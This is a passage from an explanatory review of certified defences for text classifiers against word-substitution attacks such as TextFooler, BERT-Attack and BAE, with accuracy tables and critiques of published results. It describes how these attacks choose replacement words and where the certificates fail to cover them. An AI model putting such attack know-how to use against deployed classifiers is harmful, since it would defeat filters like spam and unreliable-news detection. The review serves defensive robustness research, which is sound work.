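3. Calculate the smallest and largest value that each unit in the next layer could take, and continue through the network.
4. Certify the text if the correct label wins even in the worst case.

If φ(w)ⱼ is entry j of the vector for word w, and S(x, i) is the set of permitted words at position i of text x, the second step gives

lower bound = min φ(w)ⱼ and upper bound = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i)

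Suppose an entry is 0.2 for the original word, and 0.5 and −0.1 for its two replacements. Its interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a is this entry and b lies between 0 and 0.3, the unit's value must lie between −0.5 and 1.0.

The intervals also include values that no real combination of words produces. The method may therefore fail to certify a safe text, but it never certifies an unsafe one. To keep the intervals narrow, Jia and colleagues trained their networks to reduce worst-case error as well as ordinary error. The table shows accuracy on IMDB for a convolutional network.

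| Training | Under the genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

An exhaustive attack on the last network would leave its accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the guarantee is tight. Achieving this guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

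The candidate lists depend on the sentence. As in the genetic attack, a language model filters up to eight counter-fitted neighbours of each word. Here it scores each neighbour together with the six words on either side, and keeps it if it lowers the log-probability of that stretch of text by no more than 5. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original text. In the genetic attack, each change could permit or forbid others, so there was no fixed set to prove anything about.

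This guarantee doesn't cover a masked language model's proposals, because BERT can suggest any word in its vocabulary. The published BERT-Attack fixes its candidates from the original text, so a defender with the same BERT could, in principle, list them and compute intervals. But including words as different as "cat" and "dog" would make the intervals much wider. BAE is even harder to cover because it masks the altered text again after each change and can also insert words.

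TextFooler can also choose replacements that the certificate doesn't cover, even though both use the same kind of word vectors. TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word, while the certificate covers at most eight.

Model depth is another obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied interval bounds to BERT and obtained no usable certificate, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

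### Certificates by vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text with words replaced at random, classifies each copy and takes a vote. It draws the replacements for each position from a pool of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the pool changes, but the old and new pools usually overlap.

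Let q be the smallest share of a word's pool that also belongs to the pool of any permitted synonym. If the attacker changes several words, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

1 − (the product of q over the changed words)

The text is safe if the winning label's lead is more than twice this amount. Suppose q is 0.9 for every word and the vote is 95% to 5%, a lead of 0.90. Five changes can shift each share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Twice that is 0.82, which is less than the lead, so the label can't change. With six changes, the doubled figure rises to 0.94, and the guarantee fails. In practice, many synonyms have identical pools, so swapping one for another doesn't shift the vote at all.

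On IMDB, Ye and colleagues' defence certified 87.35% of reviews for BERT, even if the attacker could change every word. An undefended BERT had 91% accuracy, which TextFooler reduced to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that their system's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but that holds only if TextFooler keeps to their synonym table. The table requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's released code accepts 0.5. They leave attacks that use words outside the table, which they call the "out-of-list attack", to future work. The result also depends heavily on the dataset, as a convolutional network with the same defence had a certified accuracy of only 24.92% on Amazon reviews.

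### Certificates for any word

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that earlier certificates unrealistically assume the defender knows how the attacker finds synonyms. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) similarly describes defences as brittle when they lack the attacker's list of replacement words. Zeng and colleagues therefore mask words at random instead of replacing them from a list. They certified more than half of their test texts against any change of five words on AG's News and two words on SST-2.

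Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words at random, which also lets them cover insertions and deletions. If the system deletes 90% of the words in each copy, any one altered word survives in only a tenth of the copies and can affect only those votes. With a deletion rate p and a lead of m in the vote, the label is safe against r edits of any kind, where

r = log_p(1 − m/2), rounded down

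With p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.90, r is 5. (The vote shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence and not with certainty.)

Real texts usually get less protection. The median certificate covered two edits on both AG's News and IMDB. In the original papers, BERT-Attack changed six or seven words in an average AG's News item and TextFooler changed nine, so most such attacks would exceed that two-edit limit. *Text-CRS* (2023) offers separate certificates for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, but Huang and colleagues argue that these give no guarantee against arbitrary edits in texts of more than two words.

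A certificate that allows any replacement word has a further problem in sentiment tasks. If it covers one edit to "The food was good", the classifier must still label "The food was bad" as positive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a review's sentiment can depend on a single adjective. The guarantee makes more sense for long texts in which no single word decides the label.

Random deletion also helps against attacks that the certificate doesn't cover. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent under each of three attacks, first without the defence and then with it. BAE-I is the version of BAE that only inserts words. In the last two datasets, the task is to classify whether a news article comes from an unreliable source.

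| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 22.1 / 56.1 | 29.0 / 54.4 | 58.5 / 78.1 |
| IMDB | 8.0 / 54.0 | 9.2 / 55.3 | 28.1 / 71.1 |
| Spam emails | 36.2 / 95.5 | 54.6 / 94.7 | 94.8 / 94.9 |
| LUN | 64.6 / 93.9 | 57.2 / 92.4 | 80.1 / 96.6 |
| SatNews | 50.7 / 83.5 | 51.3 / 83.3 | 58.6 / 91.7 |

With the defence, accuracy is almost the same under TextFooler as under BERT-Attack on every dataset, as expected, since the method uses no word list. Unlike Hauser and colleagues, Huang and colleagues attacked the whole defended system. But they stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, and the defended system classifies 100 copies for every query. Some of the improvement may therefore come from attacks that ran out of time.

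Some defences still use fixed lists. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also call it unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's synonyms, but their own guarantee covers only replacements from a word's eight nearest neighbours. They train convolutional and LSTM networks so that small changes in the word vectors can change the output only a little. Their headline result is a gain of 23.4 percentage points in "certified robust accuracy" over *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method.

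That figure comes from running an attack, not from computing certificates, and the gain may not be real. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, their convolutional network was 63.3% accurate and kept 90.7% of its correct answers under attack, which is about 57% of all texts. The earlier method scored 67.3% under the same attack. If the 67.3% is a share of all texts, as the description in the 2025 paper suggests, the earlier method did better.

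### Newer models

RoBERTa, which came out a year after BERT, was no safer than BERT on film reviews. In tests by Huang and colleagues, TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB to 8.0%, compared with 13.6% for BERT in the original TextFooler paper. RoBERTa held up better on spam and unreliable news, which real attackers have most reason to target. One likely reason is that the evidence in such texts is spread over many words, although the ten-minute limit may also have helped. The main results count any change from the original label as an error, with no check by human readers.

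More recent tests of BERT give even higher success rates. In December 2025, Enhos and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 99.0% of IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack on 99.6% and BAE on 55.3%. They fine-tuned their classifier on only 1,000 labelled reviews, which may have made it unusually fragile.

People checked only the texts from Enhos and colleagues' own attack, which takes its replacements from TextFooler runs. Five English teachers each labelled 100 altered texts, and on average 95.6 of their labels matched the original sentiment. They rated the texts' similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the sentences "clunky" or "unnatural".

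Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, are much more optimistic about newer models. They report that TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, a language model Google released in 2022, and that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa. By contrast, TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of 48 texts.

The evidence for this is very weak. Flan-T5 classified only 35% of the original texts correctly, below the 50% or so expected from guessing between positive and negative. The classifier was evidently not working as intended, and a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything is hard to attack. One of the RoBERTa tests involved only seven attacks, and Gidatkar and colleagues give RoBERTa's original accuracy as 35% in one place and 20% in another. They report no human check of the altered texts. Their RoBERTa result also conflicts with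 that of Huang and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 texts from each of five datasets and found RoBERTa vulnerable to BERT-Attack on all of them.

Another way to test a new model is to give it texts that fooled older ones. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, call this a "static" attack, as opposed to a "targeted" attack, which queries the model under test. Each of their static texts had fooled BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They also used the film-review part of Adversarial GLUE, whose labels people had checked. Training on altered texts improved robustness more than the architecture change they were studying. They conclude that large language models lack robustness too.

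A static test takes little compute and is repeatable, and people need to check its labels only once. However, it favours newer models, because the attack never adapts to them. A high score on Adversarial GLUE would show that a model avoids the particular mistakes of earlier models, but a fresh search with the same candidate sets might still find others. The models in all these tests date from 2018 to 2022, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest language models of 2026 would perform as classifiers.
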